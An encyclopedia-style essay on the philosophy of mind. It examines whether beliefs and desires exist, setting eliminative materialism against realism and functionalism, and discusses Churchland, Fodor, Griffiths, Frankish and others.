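# Are beliefs and desires real? Eliminativism, folk psychology and the evidence from neuroscience

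## Beliefs, desires and folk psychology

Whether beliefs and desires are real is a question in the philosophy of mind about the states people cite to explain what someone did. For example, a woman walks to the shop because she wants bread and believes that the shop sells it. People often give explanations like this and rely on them. Realists about beliefs hold that many of these explanations are true, because the woman really has a belief and a desire that together cause her to walk. Eliminativists hold that she has no such states. They accept that something in her brain moved her legs, but deny that it was a belief, just as the cause of an epileptic seizure was not a demon. Most philosophers of mind today take some form of realism for granted, though they disagree a good deal about which form, and several views fall between realism and denial.

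### Attitudes and their contents

Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, a term that probably comes from Bertrand Russell. A proposition is what a that-clause expresses, such as "that the shop sells bread" or "that it will rain". A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition, so hoping, fearing and suspecting are propositional attitudes too. The proposition gives the state its content, which is what the belief or desire is about. Two people can have different attitudes to the same content, as when the woman fears that it will rain and her neighbour, a farmer, hopes that it will. Content also doesn't depend on a particular language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses the example of Galileo, who would have used Italian to express his belief that the earth moves. An English speaker who thinks that the earth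 moves has the same belief.

The woman's desire fits this scheme a little awkwardly, since "bread" names a thing and not a proposition. Philosophers usually restate it as a desire that she have some bread, though some doubt that every state of this sort can be accurately restated this way.

Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a detective follows a man with a shopping list and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the detective can correct his mistake by changing the word. If the man's own list says "butter" and he comes home with margarine, changing the word on the list corrects nothing. Anscombe was writing about intention, but the contrast also applies to beliefs and desires. A belief has a mind-to-world direction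 of fit because it ought to match the facts and is false if it does not. A desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit. If a shop has run out of bread, a customer's desire for bread goes unsatisfied, but she has not made a mistake in having it.

An investigator who found a state about bread in someone's head would therefore still have to find out what the state did before knowing whether it was a belief or a desire.

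### Folk psychology

Folk psychology is the everyday practice and lore of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and other mental states. Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay*, describe it as a network of principles that make up a kind of common-sense theory of behaviour. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the reality of beliefs, tried to state one of these principles. Applied to a woman going out for bread, his version is roughly that if she wants bread, believes she will have none unless she goes to the shop, and believes she can go, then, other things being equal, she will try to go.

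People use this principle without reciting it, and most could not state it if asked. They can also use it to predict other people's predictions. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party. A friend predicts that he will stay at home, and someone who knows what the friend knows can predict the friend's prediction. The principle also covers cases that never happened. For example, if the woman had believed that the shop was shut, she would have gone somewhere else.

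The phrase "other things being equal" covers many exceptions. The woman may want to stay on the sofa more than she wants bread, or there may be a fierce dog at the gate. Fodor thought these exceptions were harmless, because every science except basic physics has laws with exceptions, and because a principle compatible with any behaviour could not be as useful as this one clearly is.

De Brigard (2007), in *What Was I Thinking?*, compares folk psychology with folk physics, the understanding of ordinary objects that lets a child catch a ball or judge which branch will hold. The comparison gives some support to both defenders and critics of folk psychology. Folk physics works well for everyday objects, but physicists have found that many natural assumptions about motion are false, such as the assumption that a moving object needs a constant push to keep going. A folk theory's usefulness is therefore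 some evidence that it is true, but not proof.

### Cause and content

Folk psychology credits a belief with two properties. The belief causes behaviour, and it is about something.

The causal claim rests partly on the word "because". Suppose the woman also wants some fresh air. She may know that this is another reason to walk to the shop, but perhaps this time she went only for the bread. *A Defense of Intentional Realism* (Klempner, 1997) restates Donald Davidson's argument that the only plausible way to distinguish the reason she acted on from her other reasons is that it caused her to act. Many philosophers in the first half of the twentieth century, influenced by Wittgenstein and later Anscombe, held instead that citing her reason makes sense of the walk or justifies it, but does not name a cause. If they were right, a science of the causes of movement would not be competing with folk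 psychology. Davidson's view has since become dominant, and philosophers arguing about eliminativism mostly take it for granted.

Experimenters have also tried to measure the effects of belief. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe a placebo design in which some smokers get cigarettes with nicotine and others get cigarettes without it. The researchers tell half of each group that their cigarettes contain nicotine and the other half that they do not, which separates the effect of the drug from the effect of thinking one has had it. Gu and colleagues (2015) found that believing one was getting nicotine affected cravings, and a form of learning from reward, more than the nicotine did. This is good evidence that what people take to be true affects them. It is weaker evidence for beliefs as folk psychology conceives of them, since the experimenters varied what the smokers heard,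 and an eliminativist can accept the result while denying that the inner state this altered was a belief.

Ordinary speakers may assume less about beliefs than philosophers suppose. In *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, Komorowska-Mach doubts that they see beliefs as concrete inner causes, and offers a different explanation of why everyday talk gives that impression. If this is right, folk psychology is harder to refute, because discoveries about the brain can refute only its assumptions about what is inside the head.

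Content is the stranger of the two properties. Stones and rivers are not about anything and cannot be true or false. Sentences and maps can be about things, and can be true or false, but plausibly only because people use them to say things, whereas a belief seems to have its content without anyone using it. Content also appears to affect what people do even when it is false. If the shop closed down last week and the woman has not heard, she still walks there to buy bread. To explain why, we have to mention that she thinks the shop is open, since it no longer is.

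The causal relations among beliefs also seem to match the logical relations among their contents. Someone who believes that a shop is open if its light is on, and who also believes that the light is on, will normally come to believe that the shop is open. The first two beliefs cause the third, and their contents logically imply its content. Fodor thought that computers showed how this could happen in a physical thing. A computer responds only to the physical form of its symbols, but an engineer can design it so that its steps follow the logical relations among the symbols' meanings.

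In a 1985 essay, Fodor counted someone as a realist about propositional attitudes if they accept two claims. The first is that there are mental states that cause behaviour, at least roughly as the generalisations of folk psychology describe. The second is that these same states are "semantically evaluable", meaning that they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied by the world. Almost everyone agrees that behaviour has inner causes and that spoken sentences have content, but a realist in Fodor's sense must also hold that the same inner states both cause behaviour and have content.

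In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor split the causal claim in two, which made three conditions, and proposed that vindicating the attitudes means showing that a respectable science could include states that meet them. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, a critical notice of the book, went along with the conditions but were not sure they had any intuitions about what is essential to a belief. They also asked why science should matter here, since no respectable science mentions comfortable chairs or legally binding sales, and nobody concludes that these don't exist. They answered on Fodor's behalf that the attitudes figure in causal explanations, and those explanations are false if no respectable science has room for the attitudes. One could still keep the word "belief", as people still call someone phlegmatic without supposing that they have too much phlegm, but Jones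 and colleagues did not think a belief that explained nothing would be worth arguing over.

### Vehicles, roles and neurons

If a belief is a physical state with a content, the state or structure that carries the content is called its vehicle, as ink carries a sentence. The properties of the two can differ completely, since black ink can carry a sentence about snow. Fodor's theory takes the comparison almost literally, holding that to believe something is to have a sentence of an inner code stored in one's head. Klempner, who rejects the theory, says it implies that someone with the right scanner and enough psychology could point to a bit of a man's brain and truthfully call it his belief that snow is white, just as a reader can point to a sentence on a page.

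On the most common view, a brain state would count as a belief, and not a desire or a memory of a song, because of its functional role, meaning its pattern of causes and effects. Mandelbaum and Ballarini divide the role of belief into input, output and internal conditions. The input condition is that evidence typically produces the belief, as when the woman sees loaves in the shop window. The output condition is that the belief typically leads her to act in ways that would get her what she wants if it were true. The internal condition is that she treats its content as settled when she reasons about other things, such as whether to bake.

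A realiser is the physical state that fills a functional role in a given creature. The word "heart" picks out an organ by the job it does, but Klempner notes that people still call the organ a heart when it is in a jar and will never pump again. Talk of beliefs can shift in the same way between the role and its realiser, and some arguments about whether beliefs are "in the brain" depend on which of the two the speaker means.

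In humans, the obvious place to look for vehicles and realisers is among the neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain. A neuron collects input from other neurons, and when that input pushes its voltage past a threshold, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along its length. A given neuron's spikes are much alike, so a "firing pattern" is just which neurons fire, how often and in what order. At a synapse, where two neurons meet, a spike usually releases a chemical that makes the second neuron more or less likely to fire. Learning changes the strength of these connections, and the changes can last for years.

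The difference between firing and connection strength matters for belief. The woman believes that the shop sells bread even when she is asleep or thinking about something else. Mandelbaum and Ballarini call this a standing belief, and an occurrent one when it is at the front of her mind. A firing pattern might be the vehicle of the occurrent belief. The standing belief has to outlast any such pattern, so its vehicle, if it has one, more probably lies in the strengths of many synapses. Those synapses may also store much else, and it is far from obvious that anyone could pick out the part that is her belief about the shop.

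Neuroscientists can also find neurons whose firing rate varies with something outside the body. Some cells in the visual cortex, for example, fire fastest when an edge at a particular angle appears in a particular part of the visual field. Eliminativists and realists both accept such findings but disagree about whether a cell that responds to edges is about edges in the way that the woman's belief is about the shop.

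### Four expectations of a finished neuroscience

Dualists hold that the mind is not physical. They expect a finished neuroscience to describe how the brain works but leave out the woman's belief, so folk psychology would survive alongside it as an account of the nonphysical mind. Identity theorists hold that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, as lightning is a kind of electrical discharge. They expect a finished neuroscience to describe beliefs in neural terms, and folk psychology to translate into it fairly smoothly.

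Functionalists hold that to have a belief is to have some state that plays the role of a belief. On their view, neuroscientists will discover what plays that role in humans, and something quite different may play it in an octopus. Folk psychology can therefore, they argue, keep its categories even if no single kind of neural state matches them. Eliminativists expect a finished neuroscience to contain nothing with even roughly the effects and contents that folk psychology ascribes to beliefs, and to replace folk psychology altogether.

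The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* points out that eliminativists agree with dualists that nobody will ever identify beliefs with events in the brain. Dualists think so because they take beliefs to be something over and above the brain, and eliminativists because they think there are no beliefs. Functionalism and eliminativism are also less sharply divided than they look. David Lewis, a functionalist, held that the platitudes of folk psychology together define a role for each mental state, which a real state has to fill more or less well. If nothing comes close to filling the role, then on Lewis's account there is no such state. A functionalist can therefore agree with the eliminativist about what it would take for there to be no beliefs, and disagree only about whether that is the case.

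### Where the eliminativist idea came from

In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), C. D. Broad considered a "pure materialism" on which mental terms apply to nothing. He rejected it as self-contradictory because it implies that people misjudge their own minds, and a misjudgement is itself a mental state. The idea became a serious option only after Wilfrid Sellars suggested in 1956 that people's conception of the mind is a kind of theory. In Sellars's story, as De Brigard summarises it, a community can talk only about observable behaviour until a man named Jones explains what people say as the end of a process that begins with unobservable inner episodes. Sellars thought Jones's theory was true, but a theory can be false, and others took up that possibility. W. V. O. Quine asked in 1960, "The bodily states exist anyway; why add the others?", but went on to doubt that abolishing mental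 states really differed from explaining them as bodily ones. Paul Feyerabend argued in 1963 that common sense conceives of mental states as essentially non-physical, so any form of materialism implies that there are none. Richard Rorty, in his "disappearance" theory of 1965, seemed to hold both that sensations do not exist and that they are nothing but brain processes. James Cornman introduced the term "eliminative materialism" in a 1968 article about Rorty's theory. Much of this early discussion was about sensations. Beliefs and desires became the main target later, above all through Paul Churchland's 1981 article, which argued that folk psychology is a false theory.

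## What it means to call a mental state an illusion

People who think that neuroscience has refuted folk psychology sometimes say that beliefs and desires are illusions. The word can express at least five claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others. The table lists what someone might mean by calling the woman's belief that the shop sells bread an illusion, with a more familiar case of each kind for comparison.

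| What the speaker may mean | What this denies | What this leaves standing | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are no beliefs | That anyone has ever believed anything | What people do, and the brain states that cause it | Demons |
| There are beliefs, but they are not as they seem | Some of what people ordinarily think about beliefs | Beliefs, under a better description | Light |
| There are beliefs, but "belief" is a poor scientific category | That scientists should sort mental states into beliefs and others | Each particular belief, and everyday talk about beliefs | Weeds |
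| Talk of beliefs is a useful fiction | That such talk literally describes inner states | The talk, and its use in predicting people | A "broken heart" |
| People often misreport which beliefs and desires they have | That people reliably know their own minds | Beliefs and desires, including the ones people get wrong | A man's mistake about his own motive |

Strictly speaking, only someone who says that beliefs don't exist is an eliminativist. A person might instead claim that beliefs are not as they seem, that "belief" is a poor category, or that people misreport their beliefs. These three claims could all be true together, but each requires that beliefs exist.

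### Demons and light

In the mid-1970s the philosopher Steven Savitt distinguished two kinds of theory change. In a retentive change, scientists keep an entity from the old theory but describe it better. In an eliminative change, they conclude that the entity never existed.

Light is the standard example of a retentive change. The discovery that light is a form of electromagnetic radiation overturned much of what people had thought about it, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no one ever concluded that light did not exist. Demons are an example of elimination. People once blamed them for bizarre behaviour that doctors now explain by schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome and other disorders. Nothing in the modern explanations resembles a malevolent spirit closely enough for anyone to say that this is what demons turned out to be.

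The old theory was badly wrong in both cases, so finding serious mistakes in folk psychology is not enough to show that beliefs don't exist. A realist also can't settle the question by pointing out that something in the woman's brain sent her to the shop, since the bizarre behaviour had real causes too. The answer depends on whether anything in the new theory is close enough to what people had been talking about, and philosophers disagree about how close it has to be.

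A word can fall out of use even though the thing it named was real. Doctors no longer use the word "consumption", but the people who used it were talking about tuberculosis. Levy makes a similar point about depression in *Is Neurolaw Conceptually Confused?* If scientists identified depression with a chemical state of the brain, they would have learned something about depression, whereas the scientists who gave up phlogiston (the substance that burning things supposedly release) learned that it didn't exist.

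Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, summarise the usual argument that there are no beliefs. On this argument, a state is a belief only if it fits folk psychology's description of belief, and nothing does because folk psychology is false. But light exists even though nothing fits everything people once thought about it. The argument therefore works only if the description is limited to what a state must be like to count as a belief at all. Realists can accept that folk psychology contains many errors while denying that any of them concern those essentials.

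### Why one cannot say both

Rorty's disappearance theory seemed to imply both that sensations, such as pains, do not exist and that they are brain processes. Lycan and Pappas (1972), in *What is eliminative materialism?*, argued that such a view reduces to one of these two claims. They began by asking whether the meaning of "sensation" rules out that a sensation could be a brain process.

Suppose that the word "sensation" implies something non-physical. A materialist holds that if there are any sensations, they are brain processes. For the materialist, then, there are no sensations, and everyone who has ever reported one has said something false. This is eliminativism, and Rorty had hoped to avoid the conclusion that ordinary reports of pain are false.

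Suppose the meaning of "sensation" leaves open whether sensations are brain processes. According to Rorty, what people call "sensations" are brain processes, so the word picks out things that exist. "There are Xs" is true if the things "X" picks out exist. So "There are sensations" is true, and Rorty has only restated the identity theory.

Rorty thought people still say that there are tables, although tables are clouds of molecules, because giving up the word "table" would be monstrously inconvenient. They no longer say that there are demons because giving up that word is not. Lycan and Pappas replied that Rorty had also admitted that giving up "sensation" would be extremely impractical, so by his own test sensations belong with tables. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, defends Quine and Rorty against the charge of confusion, arguing that they knew the distinction between reducing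 and eliminating but denied that it mattered much. That may be right as history, but it doesn't explain why Rorty grouped sensations with demons when he took the difference between demons and tables to be one of convenience.

The argument applies to beliefs with little change. If the woman's belief is a pattern of connections among neurons, and that pattern exists, then she has the belief. People sometimes call the belief an illusion because it is only such a pattern, but to conclude that she has no belief, they must also argue that the pattern falls so far short of what "belief" means that the word does not refer to it. Lycan and Pappas's argument shows only that eliminativists need this further step, and leaves open whether the pattern does fall that far short.

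### Weeds, jade and emotions

Weeds exist, but botanists have little use for the category, because whether a plant is a weed depends on whether people want it where it is growing, and the category cuts across botanical ones. Someone could similarly hold that the woman really does believe that the shop sells bread, but that psychologists would do better to sort mental states in some other way. Stephen Stich argued for something like this in 1983. He thought that folk psychology's way of sorting beliefs, by their content, was too vague for science and broke down for very young children and people with mental illnesses. He recognised that this was not enough to show that there are no beliefs.

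Philosophers have worked out the idea in more detail for other mental categories. Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that psychologists should stop treating emotion as a single category. Some emotions, such as fear of a sudden threat, are quick, automatic reactions that evolved. Others, such as jealousy and shame, depend much more on what a person thinks, and still others are largely products of a culture. Griffiths thought the mechanisms behind these were almost certainly very different. He compared emotion with jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which chemists have to study separately.

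Edouard Machery has made a similar case about concepts, as psychologists use the term. What a person stores about dogs may include a prototype (a summary of what dogs are typically like), exemplars (memories of particular dogs) and a theory of why dogs are as they are. Machery argues that these three sorts of information do not form a natural kind, by which he means a class whose members share many properties because of some common causal mechanism. He also argues that using the word "concept" probably keeps psychologists from finding better categories.

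Griffiths has described his position as a form of eliminativism, and other philosophers use the word in the same way. Ramsey (2021), in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, thinks this is a mistake and proposes to speak instead of dissolving a category, or kind dissolution. The claim that a category groups its members badly is incompatible with the claim that it has no members, because a category must have members in order to group them badly. If psychologists took Griffiths's advice, fear and shame would be as real as before, so the change would be retentive rather than eliminative. Ramsey also finds it ironic that these philosophers object to using one label for very different things and then do so themselves with "eliminativism".

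Showing that a concept doesn't pick out a scientific kind is different from showing that nothing falls under it, but the two are easy to confuse. Griffiths wrote that there is no such thing as emotion in the sense in which "there is really no such thing as jade", but jade bracelets exist. Levy proposes eliminating the concept of weakness of will, and takes this to mean that nobody has ever been weak-willed. In an earlier paper, he argued that the concept does not correspond to a psychological kind. That supports dropping "weakness of will" from psychology, but it doesn't obviously show that a man who eats the cake he had resolved to leave alone is not weak-willed.

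Tümkaya objects to Ramsey's classification, arguing that the founders of eliminativism were mainly proposing a method for revising, replacing or retiring psychological concepts as science advances, and that Griffiths and Machery apply this method. If so, the word "eliminativism" has a broader history than Ramsey allows. But Tümkaya accepts that eliminating a term is different from eliminating a kind of thing, and that distinction is what matters for the question of whether beliefs exist.

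A different objection is that arguments for kind dissolution rely on disputed standards for a good scientific category. Many philosophers deny that a category is bad merely because its members are varied. If variety were enough to disqualify a category, psychologists would probably have to give up "memory" and "inference". Hochstein, in *Categorizing the Mental*, finds that even jade is a worse example than Griffiths supposed. Geologists use the category because jadeite and nephrite typically occur with the same type of rock, both crystallise from watery fluids, and both preserve a record of what happens where tectonic plates converge.

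Hochstein also borrows an example about the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in forming memories. No two hippocampi are exactly alike, so if every difference between mechanisms defined a separate kind, there would be as many kinds of memory formation as hippocampi. Which differences matter depends on what the researcher wants to find out. Griffiths could accept some of this, since he allows that "pet" may be a good category in a theory of domestication and a bad one in physiology. Hochstein answers that researchers' aims vary as much within psychology as they do between sciences. He doesn't defend "emotion" or "concept", and thinks psychologists may yet drop both.

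This seems to be a good reply to anyone who argues that a category must go because it does not fit the one correct scheme, but it leaves room for more local arguments. Taylor and Vickers (2017), in *Conceptual Fragmentation and the Rise of Eliminativism*, propose deciding such cases one at a time, according to the term and the debate in which it is used. Irvine and Sprevak add that scientists rarely abandon a way of talking, however faulty, until they have a better one. An argument for dropping "belief" from psychology would therefore need to describe the categories that should replace it and show that psychologists could do more with them. Even if such an argument succeeded, the woman would still have her belief about the shop.

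### Fictions and mistakes about oneself

Saying that a widower has a broken heart tells people that he is grieving, and perhaps that they should not press him to come to a party, even though his heart is not literally broken. Mental fictionalists think that talk of beliefs works in a similar way. On their view, "She believes that the shop sells bread" helps people predict what the woman will do without literally describing a state inside her. Gough (2025), in *Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia*, quotes a recent statement of the view by the philosopher Toon: "the mind is a useful fiction".

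Fictionalists keep talking about things they think don't exist. Weeds are the opposite case, because they exist but botanists can do without the word. The physicist Ernst Mach took the fictionalist's attitude to atoms, denying that they existed but thinking that physicists should keep talking about them because it helped them make predictions. Atoms turned out to be real, which is a reason for caution about fictionalism, but talk can be useful without being literally true, as when we say someone has a broken heart.

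In the remaining sense of "illusion", a person is mistaken about their own mental states. Suppose a man says he took a job in another town for the salary. His friends know that he turned down a better-paid job at home and that a woman he hopes to marry lives in the new town, so they think he moved to be near her. If they are right, he is mistaken about his motive, but he did have one. His friends are still using folk psychology to explain his choice, perhaps better than he does.

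Psychologists have a good deal of evidence that people often make mistakes like this, but it is therefore not direct evidence against beliefs and desires. It does weaken one argument for them, that each of us can tell by looking inward that we have them. Paul Churchland has suggested that what people find when they look inward may depend on the theory they already hold, much as people who believed in demons "saw" them. But even if introspection is unreliable, there may still be beliefs and desires for it to observe. An eliminativist would still have to show that the man's report was wrong because he had no motive at all.

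### Illusionism about consciousness

In the philosophy of consciousness, "illusionism" is a view about phenomenal consciousness, not about beliefs. Phenomenal consciousness is the way it feels to taste coffee or have a toothache. Many philosophers think these felt qualities are real properties of experiences and are very hard to explain in physical terms.

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares the problem of explaining consciousness to that of explaining a man who seems to move objects by thought alone. Investigators could accept that he has this power and revise physics, accept it and explain it by known forces such as electromagnetism, or conclude that it is a trick and try to find out how he does it. Illusionists take the third approach to phenomenal feels. They hold that introspection gives people a partial and distorted view of complicated physical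 states, so these states seem to have simple feels that they lack.

Frankish distinguishes this from a weaker view, on which the feels are real but lack some of the features people ascribe to them, such as being private or impossible to describe. The weaker view treats feels as physicists treated light, while Frankish's own view is closer to the treatment of demons. But people can simply stop believing in demons, whereas experiences go on seeming to have feels even to someone who accepts that they have none, just as a visual illusion persists when one knows how it works. This is partly why Frankish avoids the word "eliminativism", which suggests that belief in phenomenal consciousness is simply a theoretical error. Churchland thinks that belief in beliefs is just that kind of error, so "illusion" is not a very good word for his view.

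Frankish also avoids the word because it suggests a wider rejection of folk psychology, which illusionism does not require. As Irvine and Sprevak explain, someone who denies that phenomenal feels exist can still accept that people have judgements, beliefs and desires about them. A woman may judge that her toothache has a certain indescribable quality, want the toothache to stop, and be wrong only about the quality. In an exchange published in *Phenomenal Consciousness*, Frankish compares phenomenal properties to ghosts, which are not real although people have beliefs about them, and says that phenomenal properties exist only as objects of mental attitudes.

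Frankish's illusionism therefore relies on states with content, because a state that represented nothing could not misrepresent an experience. These states need not all be beliefs, since Frankish allows that introspection might first produce something more like a perception, on which people then base their judgements. An illusionist could in principle accept such inner representations and still doubt that anyone has beliefs as folk psychology conceives of them. But an illusionist can also consistently accept beliefs and say that the illusion consists partly in having false ones. An eliminativist about beliefs cannot describe people's mistake in this way, which was Broad's objection.

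## The argument that folk psychology is a false theory

An eliminativist has to show that nothing comes close enough to what people call a belief for the word to apply to it. The best-known attempt is Paul Churchland's *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). Churchland does not number the steps of the argument, but they are roughly these:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory. It has laws, and words such as "belief" get their meaning from those laws.
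2. It leaves much of mental life unexplained, including sleep, learning, memory and mental illness.
3. It has hardly improved since the time of Sophocles.
4. Its categories don't fit with what biologists and neuroscientists have found out about human beings.
5. A theory with these faults is a serious candidate for elimination.
6. So folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination, along with the beliefs and desires it describes.

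Churchland allows that neuroscientists may yet find states that match beliefs, and asks only that people take seriously the possibility that they won't. In one place he goes further and calls folk psychology "quite probably" false. But even if it is false, beliefs might still exist. Stich and Ravenscroft (1993), in *What is Folk Psychology?*, separate the claim that folk psychology is badly mistaken from the claim that beliefs don't exist, and find that eliminativist writing leaves the relation between the two rather unclear.

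### The laws of folk psychology

Churchland starts from the fact that people explain and predict one another remarkably well. He thinks that explaining requires laws, at least rough ones, so people must share an unspoken grasp of laws about the mind. One of his examples is that anyone who fears that something is the case wants it not to be the case. Another is that anyone who believes one thing, and believes that a second thing is true if the first is, will believe the second thing too, unless they are confused or distracted. Let x stand for any person and p and q for any propositions, and read ∀ as "for every", ∧ as "and" and → as "if … then". The two laws are then:

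∀x ∀p [x fears p → x desires not-p]

∀x ∀p ∀q [(x believes p ∧ x believes (p → q)) → x believes q], barring confusion or distraction

Churchland sets them beside a law of physics, in which x is any object, m its mass and f the net force on it:

∀x ∀m ∀f [(x has mass m ∧ x undergoes force f) → x accelerates at f/m]

Churchland argues that using propositions to describe beliefs is no more mysterious than using numbers to describe masses. A proposition completes the phrase "believes that …", just as a number completes "has a mass of … kilograms". The law about belief depends on a relation between propositions, since q follows from p and "if p then q", just as the physical law depends on a relation between numbers, since the acceleration is f divided by m. Churchland was answering some philosophers who had argued that beliefs must be unlike anything physical because their contents are propositions.

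The laws of folk psychology resemble physical laws less closely than Churchland suggests. His law that people who fear something want it not to happen is false without exceptions, since a shy man may fear that he will win an election and also want to win it. Nobody can list all the exceptions. The gas law, which Churchland also cites, has exceptions too, but a physicist can say at what pressures it begins to fail.

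Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, think that laws like the one about belief describe how a rational person would think, so people's lapses don't refute them. Churchland replies that the laws still describe how people actually think and feel, even though people happen to value some of the patterns. Folk psychology also includes the law that a man who longs for something will be shattered if he learns that he can't have it, and nobody thinks that is an ideal of reason.

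### Theory, practice and simulation

Philosophers call Churchland's first premise the theory-theory. Critics influenced by Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle reject it because people use talk about beliefs for so much else, such as warning, promising and congratulating one another. Bogdan (1993), in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, describes common-sense psychology as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, and denies that it is an early theory of the mind.

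Everyday talk about beliefs and desires often does serve purposes such as warning people, but that doesn't show that beliefs exist. "The witch wants to harm your cows" was also a warning, and there were no witches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about cherubs, which may well not exist even though they don't belong to any quasi-scientific theory. It could turn out that nothing fits people's idea of a belief, even if that idea did not come from a theory.

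Simulation theorists, such as Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman, offer another account of how we predict what people will do. Suppose a neighbour wonders whether the woman will go out for bread in the rain. He imagines wanting bread and having none, lets his own decision-making run on these pretended states, and predicts that she will do whatever he decides. He doesn't need laws about how people decide, just as an engineer who tests a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel can do without some of the equations of airflow.

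Both sides have appealed to experiments with children. Three-year-olds have trouble attributing false beliefs. They tend to expect that someone will look for a toy where it now is, even if that person did not see it moved. Gordon thought that simulation explained this, because a child who simulates badly will attribute his own knowledge to everyone else. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman thought that children's understanding of the mind develops in stages, much as one theory replaces another. Stich and Ravenscroft doubt that simulation fits the experimental results very well.

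Stich had earlier argued, with Shaun Nichols, that simulation theory would ruin the case for eliminativism, because if people don't use a theory then they don't use a false one. Stich withdraws this claim in Stich and Ravenscroft (1994). "Folk psychology" can mean whatever mechanism in people's heads produces their predictions. That mechanism might consist entirely of instructions, which, like a recipe, can work badly but can't be false. The phrase can also mean the commonplaces about the mind that people accept when asked, such as that someone who watches a traffic light turn green will usually come to believe that it has. Those can be false even if nobody uses them to predict anything.

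Eliminativists can therefore accept simulation theory, but it would weaken Churchland's argument. It is reasonable to criticise a theory for explaining too little or no longer developing, but much less reasonable to criticise a set of commonplaces on those grounds if people accept them when asked but do not otherwise use them. Lycan, who defends beliefs on other grounds, notes that refuting the theory-theory would not directly refute eliminativism, but thinks it would undercut every known defence of eliminativism.

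### What ordinary people assume about beliefs

Even if folk psychology is a theory, whether neuroscience conflicts with it depends on what it implies about the inside of the head. Terence Horgan and George Graham call it "austere", meaning that it implies very little about this, so it could be true almost regardless of what neuroscientists find.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that ordinary people take beliefs to be inner states that have content and cause behaviour, but have no shared view about what these states are made of or how they work. Children can competently explain people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires by six or seven, and Egan finds no evidence that they have learned anything by then about how the mind stores information. Adults also agree to a striking extent about what other people believe, although they disagree, or have no idea,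 about what a belief is, and some may even think it is a state of an immaterial soul.

On Egan's reading, folk psychology could still turn out to be false, but only in strange circumstances. She imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists are moving its limbs by remote control. One could predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, but the behaviour would not come from any beliefs of its own. If most apparent humans were like this, much of folk psychology would be false. Egan points out that courts already make a similar distinction, since they would be unlikely to convict a man of murder if a hypnotist had controlled what he did.

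Two papers in *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), an issue of the journal *Studia Semiotyczne*, argue that even Egan may attribute too much to ordinary speakers, or at least that philosophers read too much into what they say. Part of Egan's evidence that people take beliefs to be causes is their use of the word "because", which she thinks means the same in "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health" as in a remark about what started a fire. Annemarie Kalis replies that people use causal words loosely and can say "because" without having any theory of causation in mind. She also reviews evidence that folk psychology varies between cultures. According to the anthropologist Matthew Carey, some communities in the Moroccan High Atlas generally explain what a man does by his other behaviour or his appearance, such as his being unshaven, and not by his beliefs or intentions. Anna Wierzbicka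 compared languages and found that every one she studied had words for knowing and wanting, but not every one had a word for believing.

This evidence shows that people talk about the mind in different ways, but it is less clear that they think about it differently. Carey does not conclude that the Moroccan villagers have no idea of an inner life. Another anthropologist, Lawrence Rosen, describes communities under political oppression that protect themselves by acting as if they had no inner lives, though they presumably have a good idea of what they are hiding.

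Komorowska-Mach thinks that people first understand one another without words, by grasping another person's whole situation and outlook. When they describe this understanding to someone else, their language makes them divide it into separate items, such as a belief and a worry. She compares belief with wind. A man can correctly say that he has a headache because it is windy without supposing that windiness is an object. People also never ask exactly how many beliefs someone has about a shop, as they might if they thought of beliefs as separate things. She offers this account only as a plausible alternative, and thinks that those who say ordinary people are realists about beliefs must prove that claim.

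But the less people assume about beliefs, the less realists have to defend. If "She believes that the shop sells bread" means only that something about the woman's outlook explains her walk, the sentence is probably true, but its truth doesn't show that her walk is caused by an inner state with the content that the shop sells bread. Egan's reading still requires such a state, which makes it more useful to a realist than Komorowska-Mach's. It also seems to fit the way people argue about motives. A jury may have to decide whether a man took an umbrella because he thought it was his or because he wanted to steal it, and the jurors assume that there is a fact about which of these led him to take it.

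### Sleep, Sophocles and the brain

Churchland gives a long list of things that folk psychology doesn't explain, including sleep, memory, mental illness, creativity, differences in intelligence, visual illusions and the ability to hit a moving car with a snowball. Horgan and Woodward reply that nobody can say in advance how much a theory ought to explain. People used to expect a theory of light to account for facts about the eye and the mind, and this held optics back. Lavoisier's chemistry dealt with how substances combine, and critics complained that it did not explain why metals are shiny. Likewise, there is no obvious reason why a theory of why people act as they do should explain sleep or throwing.

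This seems right about sleep and snowballs, but less so about learning and memory. If people have beliefs, learning includes acquiring them and memory includes keeping them. Churchland argues that folk psychology is especially bad at explaining learning. It treats learning as handling and storing propositional attitudes, but infants have to learn how to do that, so they must already be able to learn in some other way. Fodor's answer was that children are born with an inner language and don't have to learn it. Even if Fodor is wrong, Churchland has shown at most that some learning doesn't involve beliefs, which a realist can accept.

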